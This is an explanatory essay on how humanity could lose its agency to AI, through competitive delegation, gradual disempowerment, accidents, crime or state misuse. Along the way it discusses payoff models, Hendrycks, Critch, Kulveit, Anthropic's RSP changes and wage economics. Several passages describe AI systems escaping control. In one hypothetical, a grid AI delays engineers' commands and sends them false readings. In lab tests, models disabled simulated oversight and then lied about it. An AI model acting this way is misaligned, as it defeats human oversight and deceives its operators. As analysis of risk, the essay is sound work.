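# How humanity could be outcompeted by AI or lose its agency, through competition, error, crime or state misuse

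## What does it mean for humanity to be outcompeted or to lose its agency?

Human disempowerment through artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothesised outcome in which people lose, perhaps permanently, the ability to steer their own societies. In the best-known version, a machine more intelligent than its makers turns against them. Newer work describes how people could end up in much the same position without any revolt. Firms, armies and governments would hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each for a seemingly sensible reason, until people had little of importance left to decide. A human mistake, a crime or a government's abuse of AI could also cause this outcome or hasten it.

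Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system, with or without human review. Humanity would be outcompeted if organisations that delegated nearly everything kept beating human-run ones, in markets or in war, so that the human-run ones either shrank or copied their rivals. This could happen without anyone wishing people harm. Competitive pressure is the disadvantage that a person, firm or state faces when it keeps humans making the decisions and its rivals do not.

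### Agency, disempowerment and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that governments requested at a 2023 summit, defines agency as "the opportunity, ability, and freedom to enact one's choices". It treats agency as one part of autonomy. Another part is authenticity, which means that a person's values and motives are their own and not the product of manipulation. If a chatbot manipulates someone into a view, that person may be free to act on it but still lack authenticity.

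That definition fits individuals, but the worry about humanity also concerns courts, parliaments, unions and firms. Agency here therefore has the slightly wider sense of people's practical ability, alone or through institutions, to set goals, challenge decisions and change how things are run. A tenant who can appeal against an eviction has some agency, and so does an electorate that can remove a government. The ability has to be practical because a formal right of appeal gives people little agency if the official who hears the appeal cannot follow the AI system's reasoning or change its decision.

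Disempowerment is the loss of that ability. It is relative when people's share of influence falls while they stay well off, as in a country whose citizens live comfortably on the profits of an AI-run economy but whose votes change almost nothing. It is absolute when people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how absolute disempowerment could happen: capable AI spreads through the economy, displaces people from their jobs, and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. People could go hungry even if the economy were larger than ever, because they would have no claim on what it produces. A population can also lose its influence while getting richer, and would then depend on others' goodwill to stay rich, so the common argument that new technology has made people richer in the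 long run is only partly reassuring.

Loss of control is a narrower term, and it describes the AI systems more than the people. Bengio and colleagues use it for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". A surveillance system that obeys a dictator does not meet this definition, however little say his subjects have, because he controls it. Since regaining control need only be extremely costly, people can lose control of a system that has a working off switch, if nobody can bear the consequences of using it.

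### Giving control away and having it undermined

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda from a May 2026 meeting of scientists, developers and officials, draws a further distinction. People may passively cede control, or AI systems may actively undermine the measures that keep them in check to pursue their own goals. A finance ministry has ceded control if it has let an AI system draft the budget for ten years and no longer employs anyone who could draft one. An AI system that hides its actions and copies itself to another server to avoid shutdown is actively undermining control.

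Active and passive loss of control call for different evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* lists three conditions for the active form. The systems need the right capabilities, such as concealing their behaviour and carrying out long plans. They need a propensity to use those capabilities against human intentions. And somebody has to deploy them where they can do damage. The usual candidate is a misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims conflict with those of its developers, its users or society. Bengio and colleagues conclude in the report that current systems are not capable enough to cause loss of control, but this conclusion covers only the active form, and a footnote sets the passive one aside. Passive loss of control can happen without an AI deceiving anybody or planning anything. The AI only has to be useful enough that people stop doing the job themselves, so evidence that active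 loss of control is unlikely offers little reassurance about the passive form.

The two can reinforce each other, because an organisation that has stopped checking is easy to deceive. The *Singapore Consensus* says that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, including in safety evaluations, and warns that human operators may struggle to verify this oversight.

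### Who loses influence, and to whom

People often run together three quite different outcomes: all humans lose influence, nearly all humans lose it to a few, or humanity dies out.

If all humans lose influence, presidents and the owners of AI companies lose it too. They may keep their titles, but their decisions no longer determine what happens. If power passes to a few people instead, the danger comes from AI systems that obey them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) point out in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that a totalitarian government has so far needed millions of citizens willing to work for it, and that AI could let a much smaller group watch and control a population. Extinction is a separate outcome from losing influence. An engineered pandemic could kill people who were in full charge of their affairs a month earlier, and a humanity without influence might live on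 for a long time in reasonable comfort.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a global and permanent loss of human influence could plausibly end in extinction, because people need a lot of resources to flourish and would no longer be able to insist on getting them. Hendrycks and colleagues class both extinction and a permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes, from which humanity could not recover. A permanent dystopia would require lock-in, a state that the people living under it have no realistic way to reverse. Whether AI could produce lock-in must be assessed separately.

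Confusing the outcomes leads to bad remedies, because a measure that guards against one can worsen another. Restricting the most powerful AI to a few trusted parties makes terrorism harder, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that it also worsens inequality of power if those parties turn out to be untrustworthy.

### Four causes and one power grid

The same paper sorts catastrophic AI risks by cause. In malicious use, someone intends the harm. In an AI race, competition drives companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions over to them, although this is in nobody's interest. Organisational risks are accidents caused by complicated technology and the fallible institutions around it. "Rogue AIs" are misaligned systems that pursue aims of their own.

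Misuse is deliberate harmful use of AI by a person, group or state, and a bad actor is a person, group or state that intends harm or disregards it. "Rogue state" is a contested political label for a government that others accuse of ignoring international rules, and is unrelated to rogue AI. The four categories overlap, and a program called ChaosGPT belongs under both malicious use and rogue AI. An open-source project built it from OpenAI's model GPT-4 a month after that model's release in 2023, and instructed it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but got no further.

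Competition, error, crime and state misuse could each end in the same loss of agency. Suppose a national grid operator gives an AI system the job of deciding, minute by minute, which power stations run, how much energy the batteries release and which customers lose power first in a shortage. At first, engineers watch its decisions and can take over by hand. The loss would be complete once people could no longer choose how the grid runs, challenge the system's decisions or take back control.

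Competition could cause humanity to lose its agency without any dramatic event. For example, a grid operator might have people check its AI's decisions while neighbouring operators drop that check, run their grids with less spare capacity and sell cheaper electricity. Factories start moving to the neighbours, so the operator drops its own check to keep them. Over the next decade, the engineers retire and nobody trains replacements, while millions of car batteries and rooftop panels are added to the grid, too many for any control room to balance by hand. The operator can still switch the AI off, but doing so would black out the country. Hendrycks and colleagues use power grids as an example of this kind of entanglement, in which many people refuse to accept the consequences of switching the AI off.

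Malicious use has a precedent, though it did not involve AI. In 2015 a cyberwarfare unit of the Russian military hacked the Ukrainian grid and cut off power to more than 200,000 people for several hours. The outage was that short partly because Ukrainian crews could drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand. If a grid run by AI no longer had such crews, an attacker who captured its dispatch system could keep control of it for much longer. A government could also misuse the system by cutting off any district that protested. The people cut off would have lost their agency, even though this would not be loss of control in the strict sense, because somebody would still control the AI.

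Humanity could also lose its agency by accident, without a rival or an enemy. Suppose a technician installs an update and leaves one permission switched on, and an AI system begins to rewrite the safety settings at thousands of substations without anyone's approval. The new settings work well, so nobody checks them. Two years later, no engineer has an accurate picture of the grid, and only the AI system can run it. Small mistakes have hidden serious faults before. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, as Hendrycks and colleagues recount, a maintenance tag covered some indicator lights, and the operators failed to notice that a critical valve was closed.

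The system's own aims could also cause the loss of control. Suppose its developers train it to minimise outages. In the training data, manual intervention often comes just before an outage, because engineers step in when something is already going wrong. The system wrongly learns to treat the engineers as a cause of outages, so it delays their commands and sends the control room false readings that look normal. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a much milder error of this kind, in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In other laboratory tests, some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism after researchers told them to reach a goal "at all costs", then made false statements about what they had done. These experiments show that AI systems can learn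 the wrong goal, disable simulated oversight and give false accounts of their actions, but none involved a system that could keep control of a real grid against its operators.

A dispatch system that did exactly what its operator wanted would rule out this last story and perhaps the accident, but it would not stop the rivals or the saboteurs. Kulveit and colleagues likewise say that, for whole societies, aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

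The grid example makes the argument look easier than it is. A country that lost its grid in one of these ways could build another at enormous expense, and its neighbours could help. For humanity to lose its agency, something similar would have to happen in finance, food supply, defence and government across most of the world, with no outsiders left to help.

### From Butler to "gradual disempowerment"

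The idea is older than the electronic computer. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that destroyed much of its machinery after a scholar argued that machines were evolving faster than people and would end up as their masters. The scholar thought this would happen in steps too small to notice, rather than through an uprising, because people already needed machines to stay alive and would go on tending and improving them. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, returned to the idea in a 1951 lecture. He thought that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human abilities, and that people should then expect them to take control in the way *Erewhon* describes.

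Later writers on AI risk mostly concentrated on a sudden seizure of power. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered a different picture in his essay "What failure looks like" (2019), which describes both a passive and an active form of losing control. In the passive form, society becomes extremely good at pursuing whatever it can measure, and human judgement gradually loses influence over everything else. In the active form, AI systems that have developed a tendency to seek influence escape human control, perhaps during a crisis.

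The term "gradual disempowerment" came into wider use with Kulveit and colleagues' paper of January 2025, which argues that incremental progress is dangerous enough, because economies and states that no longer need people will stop serving them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this newer work, points out that gradual accounts assume, openly or not, that AI progress will continue without interruption. It is fair to question that assumption, because if progress stalled for a few decades, institutions would have time to adapt, and people's loss of influence might stop well before it became permanent.

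### What AI agents are and what they can do

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. A plain chatbot answers and waits, whereas an agent can create files, take actions on websites and pass jobs to other agents. An agent runs on an AI model, which stores what it has learned in its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Many leading developers keep their models closed, with the weights on their own servers, so they can refuse a customer or withdraw a model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. Bengio and colleagues estimate in the *Singapore Consensus* that open-weight models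 are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, abilities found only in closed models today will be publicly available within about a year.

Descriptions of what AI agents can do go out of date within months. The *International AI Safety Report*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, found that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and newer models can do far more. By July 2026, according to the *Singapore Consensus*, ordinary users could give an agent control of a browser or a whole computer, often with broad access to private files and email. OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, and its offshoots had become the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Some agents were even earning money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. New models had raised the number of known real-world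 vulnerabilities in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent. Agents still made mistakes that their test scores did not predict, and fraudsters could hijack them, which deterred many organisations from using them. The *Singapore Consensus* still said in July that agents could not actively escape human control, but it cited the *International AI Safety Report* for this, so its judgement rested on evidence from the year before.

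## Why would competition make people hand decisions to AI against their own wishes?

The delegation argument concerns a stage at which AI agents have become reliable enough that at least one competitor will let them decide alone. It runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems become able to make more and more decisions faster and more cheaply than people can.
2. Human review of those decisions costs time and money, so an organisation that drops it gains an advantage over rivals that keep it.
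3. Organisations at a disadvantage lose customers, investors or wars, and either shrink or copy the leaders.
4. No organisation can make its rivals keep human review, and no government makes all of them keep it.
5. AI systems therefore end up making most important decisions without review, even if everybody would have preferred to keep people in charge.

The incentive to automate is large. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes the potential gain for companies from replacing human labour as a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual output. It is much less clear that removing the last human check would bring a comparable gain, or that governments would not intervene.

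### A game with two firms

Suppose two insurers, A and B, use AI to settle claims and together earn $12 million a year. If both have staff check the AI's decisions, they split the money evenly. If only one drops the checks, it settles claims faster, charges less and earns $10 million, but loses $2 million a year to errors that nobody catches. If both drop the checks, neither gains an advantage, so they split the $12 million evenly again, and each loses $2 million to errors. The table gives each firm's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

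| | B keeps human review | B drops human review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human review** | A 6, B 6 | A 2, B 8 |
| **A drops human review** | A 8, B 2 | A 4, B 4 |

Both firms would rather keep review and earn 6 million each than drop it and earn 4 million each. But A earns 2 million more by dropping review whatever B does: 8 million instead of 6 if B keeps it, and 4 million instead of 2 if B drops it. B is in the same position, so both drop review and end up earning less than before. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. People could hand over decisions against their own wishes in the sense that each firm chooses freely but neither wants the result.

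Real insurers would face this choice every year, which gives them a way out. Each could keep review for as long as the other does, and drop it for good after the first breach. A firm that cheats then earns 8 million once and 4 million a year afterwards, instead of 6 million every year. Keeping review pays for any firm that values next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. But each firm also has to see whether the other still reviews claims, which is hard because, from outside, a claims department whose staff read every file looks much like one whose staff click "approve" all day. With fifty insurers instead of two, at least one is likely to be cheating.

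### How long would it take?

The two insurers calculate. Human review could also disappear without any manager changing their mind, simply because some firms grow faster than others. Suppose firms with human review hold 95% of a market and grow 5% a year, while firms without it hold the other 5% and grow 8%. Each year the ratio of unreviewed to reviewed business rises by a factor of 1.08/1.05, or about 1.029. For the unreviewed firms to reach 95% of the market, that ratio has to go from 1:19 to 19:1, which is a 361-fold increase:

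years needed = ln(361) / ln(1.08/1.05) ≈ 209

If the unreviewed firms grow 25% a year instead, they need about 34 years.

Over 209 years, governments could notice the trend, argue about it for a century and still have time to act, but 34 years is less than one working life. Competition works the same way in both cases, so the outcome depends on the size of the advantage, and anyone who calls the handover inevitable needs to estimate it.

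The advantage also has to compound. An insurer that dismisses its reviewers saves their salaries, so its profits jump once. If nothing else changes, its profits then grow at the same rate as its competitors', and it never takes over the market. To keep growing faster, it would have to use its speed to gain new customers or capital every year. However, the calculation leaves out imitation. Managers of slower firms are unlikely to lose market share for 34 years without copying the faster ones, so a large and visible advantage could spread much sooner than these figures suggest.

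Firms that keep review can still prosper. Growing at 5% a year, they are about five times their original size after 34 years, although their share of the market has fallen from 95% to 5%. The people who run them are much richer but have less influence relative to everyone else. This outcome depends on the whole market growing very quickly. In a stagnant market, the same gap between growth rates would mean that the firms with review shrank.

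### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies similar reasoning to the AI systems themselves. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ (variation), later ones resemble earlier ones (inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention), and some variants spread faster than others (differential success). These conditions don't require genes, and the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait spreads, has no term for them. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and growth, divided by average growth. For the market above, with "no human review" as the trait, the equation gives a rise from 5% to about 5.14% in the first year.

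AI systems meet all three conditions fairly easily. Companies and armies want different things from them, so they vary. Developers build new models from old code, data and designs, so the new ones resemble the old. Customers adopt some products and drop others. Evolution among AI systems could also be fast, because evolutionary change depends on the number of generations rather than years, and software can go through many versions in the time humans take to raise one child.

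This much is hard to dispute, but Hendrycks also makes the more controversial claim that the winners will be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own design at others' expense, whether or not they intend anything. Suppose one company instructs its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and some extra ones, so it will tend to earn more. Or suppose a firm has two systems, one easy to switch off and the other tangled up in its daily operations. When the firm cuts costs, it is more likely to remove the easy one and be left with the one that is hard to switch off, even though nobody wanted AI like that.

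In his account, human oversight disappears in a similar way. A company's staff at first check everything its advertising AI produces. After a year without a serious mistake, the checks seem wasteful. The company stops writing detailed instructions and asks for a new campaign based on past successes. Later it gives the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, because these help the system reach open-ended goals. Competitors that refuse to do the same fall behind.

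### Natural selection or breeding?

One of Hendrycks's own examples of evolution outside biology, the history of web browsers, raises a difficulty. Microsoft protected Internet Explorer by stopping users from removing it, but people found it slow and insecure and moved to Google's Chrome. Microsoft released the last version of Explorer in 2022 and now concentrates on Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Users did the selecting here and ended up with browsers that served them better, so the process looks more like selective breeding than natural selection.

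The same is largely true of AI products today. Developers choose which model to build on, testers look for dangerous behaviour, and dissatisfied customers leave. An AI system that harmed its users in obvious ways would not spread well. If people's choices determine which AI systems spread, usefulness to humans should be a strong advantage.

Breeding can also go wrong, because people can only select for what they notice. Breeders gave some dogs such flat faces that they struggle to breathe, because buyers liked the look and could not see the airways. Hendrycks makes the same point about AI when he distinguishes being useful from appearing useful. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that human raters judge to be true, so when the raters are wrong, a model can score better by telling them what they expect to hear. Breeders also compete, so one who refuses to produce flat-faced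 puppies may just lose the sale to another breeder.

Breeding would become something closer to natural selection if people lost the power to decide which systems get copied. This could happen if AI systems designed their successors, for example, or made the purchasing decisions. Hendrycks expects it to happen, and he describes a feedback loop in which selfish systems take more control from people, which makes room for more selfish systems. In his account, competition between companies and between states starts the loop. His Darwinian argument therefore depends on the delegation argument and is not separate evidence for it.

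Hendrycks's historical evidence is also mixed. He contrasts Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 using rules that people could inspect, with later systems that teach themselves and that nobody fully understands. Developers did give up transparency for better performance, so competition did weaken a safety property, but this does not show that the newer systems are more selfish. Hendrycks also accepts that global coordination could prevent the competition and so stop the selection, although he says the coordination required would be unprecedented.

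### Critch's production web

Hendrycks worries about the character of individual AI systems. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Critch (2021), describes a disaster for which no individual system is responsible. His story begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that managers can automate nearly all of their own jobs, and companies that decline to use it fall behind.

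The most automated companies find it quickest to deal with each other, so firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade among themselves and with robotic factories that can make almost anything. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Human employees leave with generous retirement packages. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so regulators lose the records they need to understand what is going on. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, which makes it difficult to bring a legal case against the companies, because cases under competition law depend on how well consumers are doing.

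In Critch's story, by the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web for their basic needs and cannot shut it down. The companies keep expanding production and gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, until humans go extinct.

Critch tells this story in three versions, all with the same ending. In one, software replaces the managers first, and in another, the engineers. In the third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is walking in front. Under competitive pressure,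 whenever one company or government holds back, another takes its place. Fixing or shutting down a single AI system would therefore achieve little. Critch would rather reduce the pressure itself, while also making individual systems safer.

In this story, it is unclear why an AI that really served a company's owners would help destroy the water supply they need to survive, or fail to warn them. One possible explanation is that boards of directors stop meeting regularly with the AI because the meetings slow the company down, and the AI then drifts a little further each year from what they want. That could happen, but an AI that let its owners die because they stopped checking on it would be badly misaligned, so competition alone would not explain the outcome.

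Looking after people may also cost companies too little for competition to eliminate the practice. Suppose companies that set aside resources for human needs grow 7.9% a year, and companies that do not grow 8%. By the same calculation as before, the first group would take more than 6,000 years to fall from 95% of the economy to 5%. For Critch's ending to happen, the gap in growth would have to be much larger, at least while the web is forming. Critch explains how people could lose track of an automated economy more convincingly than how they would starve in one.

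### Is AI a normal technology?

The most serious challenge to this whole argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the economy about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will meet similar obstacles, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that companies have a financial reason to keep people in charge, because AI agents without proper control can make expensive errors.

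Self-driving cars fit this view well. California suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the robotaxi business. Cruise's more cautious rival, Waymo, kept expanding.

Law can also change the payoffs. For the two insurers, dropping review wins a firm $4 million of business and costs it $2 million in errors. If courts made each firm compensate everyone its AI wrongly refused, and this raised the cost of errors to $5 million, a firm that dropped review alone would earn $5 million instead of $6 million. If its rival had already dropped review, it would earn $1 million by following and $2 million by keeping its reviewers. Because the errors would cost more than the extra business brought in, both firms would keep their reviewers without having to make an agreement or trust each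 other.

Each of these points has a decent reply. Bad AI does hurt a business, but the delegation argument is mainly about AI that works well. In Hendrycks's story, the company drops its checks because the system has gone a year without a mistake. If the country then slowly runs out of people who understand how claims work, no insurer records that loss in its accounts, and no customer can sue over it. Slow adoption delays the process but doesn't reverse it, and new companies have no old buildings or habits to change. As for law, countries compete with each other too, which is the point of Critch's third version.

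Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor find a real weakness in the delegation argument, which assumes that governments will leave the payoffs alone. Governments often change them. In aviation, medicine and banking, regulators already impose costly checks that no single company would choose. This is easier because harm in those industries shows up quickly and is easy to trace. The delegation argument is stronger where harm is slow and has no obvious victim. Aguirre, who is far more alarmed than Narayanan and Kapoor, also rejects the idea that the outcome is inevitable. He writes that AI itself will win if the race goes on, but he thinks governments could stop the race, partly because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

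### A test case: Anthropic's safety policy

In February 2026 a well-known AI developer gave up a promise about how to develop AI and named competition as a reason. The case does not directly test whether firms will hand decisions to AI. But the pressure is similar, because keeping a safeguard that everyone might want puts a firm at a disadvantage if its rivals do not keep it too.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and listed the safeguards each one required. The company pledged to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, but version 3.0 of the policy dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to "make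 unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic makes the same argument in its new policy document. If one developer paused while others carried on, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In the payoff table, this is the case where one firm keeps its safeguards and earns 2. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen, so the company was responding to competition it expected.

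Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a judgement by the research organisation RAND that the highest level of security against theft by states is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

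*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by Williams and Freund, found that the company had not lowered any safeguard already in place but had changed what it promises for the future. Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards and reserved the right to weaken them if competitors did not match them. Now it promises less, and will add stronger safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead. This resembles the insurer that keeps review only while its rival does, except that Anthropic waits for someone else to go first. If every developer adopted the same rule, none would add stronger safeguards unless one had a clear lead. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

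Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, does not think the prisoner's dilemma describes the situation. In Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Similarly, suppose insurer B does not care about unchecked errors and bears none of their cost. It then earns 6 million whether both firms keep review or both drop it, and 10 million if it alone drops it. B gains nothing from a mutual promise, so only an outside authority could make it keep its reviewers. If Karnofsky is right about his competitors, voluntary agreements between developers will be weaker than they would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

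Competition may not fully explain why Anthropic changed its safety policy. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* notes that the change came on the same day as reports that the US defence secretary was pressing Anthropic to give the military unrestricted access to Claude. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which suggests it was not a sudden surrender to the Pentagon. He also says it was mainly meant to fix a badly designed policy, under which staff felt great pressure to conclude that a model was not dangerous because finding otherwise could have forced the company to stop. Heidy Khlaaf, a scientist quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, says the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. If she is right, Anthropic never had much wish to slow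 down, so competition had little to override.

It is also unclear how firm the promise ever was. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the old policy contained an escape clause. But a reader who replied to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the promise was binding. The most cautious conclusion is that competition made a demanding promise hard to keep, even for a company that had built its reputation on safety.

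In April 2026 Anthropic reworded the policy to make clear that it remained free to pause whenever it chose. But the company gives up nothing unless it pauses, and its freedom to do so gives rivals no reason to slow down.

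## How would a loss of economic weight become a loss of political and cultural control?

Competition could explain why firms stop employing people or asking for their approval. It does not explain why people would lose their hold on governments too, since a parliament can tax an automated company and voters can tell it to. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues try to supply the missing step. They think institutions treat people tolerably well largely because they need them, and that AI could end the need. Their argument has six claims:

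1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want at present, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
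4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. A rich industry can buy favourable laws, which make it richer.
6. If all the systems drift, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A government that lets its workers starve soon has no tax revenue, so even a cruel one has a reason to keep them fed. Kulveit and colleagues say this protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody can directly test what would happen if it disappeared.

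### Wages and spending

In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite. The same people do most of the producing and most of the buying. A person can buy a coffee because thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply one, and because someone else pays that person to work. If AI replaces the workers, companies may still be able to supply the coffee, but fewer people will have the money to buy it.

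Workers' total income depends on the size of the economy and labour's share of it. Suppose AI raises output from 100 to 1,000 while prices stay the same.

| | Output | Labour's share | Labour income | Income of capital owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before AI** | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| **Labour keeps 10%** | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |
| **Labour keeps 3%** | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 970 |

Suppose the economy grows tenfold and labour's share of income falls from 60%. If the share falls to 10%, workers are two-thirds richer than before. If it falls to 3%, they have lost half their income. The break-even point is 6%. Relative disempowerment can therefore occur without absolute disempowerment, and it could go a long way while every survey of living standards showed improvement. But even the richer workers have lost influence. For every dollar workers have to spend, owners used to have 67 cents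 and now have nine dollars, so companies have much more reason to make what owners want.

### Four scenarios for wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what would decide between these outcomes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can do. The model divides all work into small tasks that need different amounts of computing power to automate. Each year, machines can do tasks that need more computing power. This lowers wages, because displaced workers crowd into the tasks that are left. Investors also build more machines, which raises wages, because the remaining human tasks are more valuable when there is more equipment to combine them with. Wages rise or fall depending on which effect is stronger.

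| Scenario | What AI can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| **Business as usual** | 1% of the remaining tasks become automatable each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output |
| **Baseline AGI** | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| **Aggressive AGI** | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| **Bout of automation** | Many tasks very soon, but a long tail stays human | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

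Workers earn a premium as long as they are the bottleneck. They lose it when capital per worker falls to Φ/(1 − Φ) or below, where Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. Korinek and Suh's simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per worker, so if nobody invested in the meantime, the premium would vanish once machines could do about 82% of tasks. From then on, an extra worker adds as much to output as an extra machine. With these starting values, the wage would drop from about 1.4 to 0.5, a fall of nearly two-thirds, and stay there while output grew by 18% a year.

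The model does not predict when any of this would happen. Korinek and Suh took the 20 and 5 years from a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The pattern is more informative than the timing. Wages can collapse while many tasks still need a human, and they can also recover. Korinek and Suh find that society could keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest, even if machines could do them.

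### Would there always be paid work for people?

Many economists would object that people can find work even if AI is better at everything, because of comparative advantage. The economics writer Noah Smith made this case in 2024. Suppose an AI system can write 100 contracts or 10 care plans an hour, and a nurse can write one contract or half a care plan. The AI gives up ten contracts for each care plan it writes, while the nurse gives up only two. Both sides gain if she writes care plans and the AI writes contracts.

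The theory is right about this, but it doesn't determine how much she will earn. Nobody will pay her more for an hour's work than it would cost to have the AI do it, and the half a care plan she writes in an hour takes the AI three minutes. If the AI costs $400 an hour, her hour is worth up to $20. If the price falls to $40, her hour is worth at most $2. She and the AI's owner still gain from trading, but she can't live on $2 an hour. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, makes a similar reply to Smith, pointing out that horses kept their comparative advantage after the combustion engine arrived but lost most of their economic value. Smith expects computing power to stay scarce enough that its owners will save it for more valuable uses. They disagree about how cheap computing will become compared with food and rent.

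Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages, though not about labour's share. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, separates bottleneck work, without which growth stalls, from supplementary work, which growth can do without. Producing energy is probably in the first group and hospitality in the second. In his model AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, at least alongside people, and no worker can earn more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Since computing power keeps growing and the human workforce doesn't, labour's share falls towards zero. More exactly:

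labour's share ≤ H / (Q + H)

Here Q is the world's total computing power and H is the amount needed to replicate all human work. Restrepo puts Q at about 10²¹ operations per second today. His lowest figure for a human brain is 10¹⁵, which makes H 8 × 10²⁴ for eight billion people. Computing power would have to grow about 8,000-fold before this ceiling fell even to 50%. His result describes where the economy ends up, perhaps a long time from now.

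Restrepo also argues that total wages would be no lower than before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so employers outside it would have to offer them at least as much in total. Some groups could still lose badly. The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. He says it fails if production needs other finite resources, because the people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them.

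A relative loss of income can turn into an absolute loss of goods such as land. Suppose a country has 100 hectares of farmland, and workers and capital owners each spend 10% of their income on it. Before AI, workers account for 6 of the 10 spent on land and get 60 hectares. If labour keeps 10% of the larger economy, they account for 10 of the 100 spent and get 10 hectares. Their income has risen by two-thirds, but they can afford only a sixth as much land. Owners might well want the rest for data centres and solar farms. Kulveit and colleagues imagine people who have unlimited entertainment, because thinking has become cheap, but struggle to afford necessities.

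Korinek and Suh get a similar result when they add a fixed resource, M, such as minerals. Once workers have lost their premium, the wage is

w = αA(K + L)^(α − 1) M^(1 − α)

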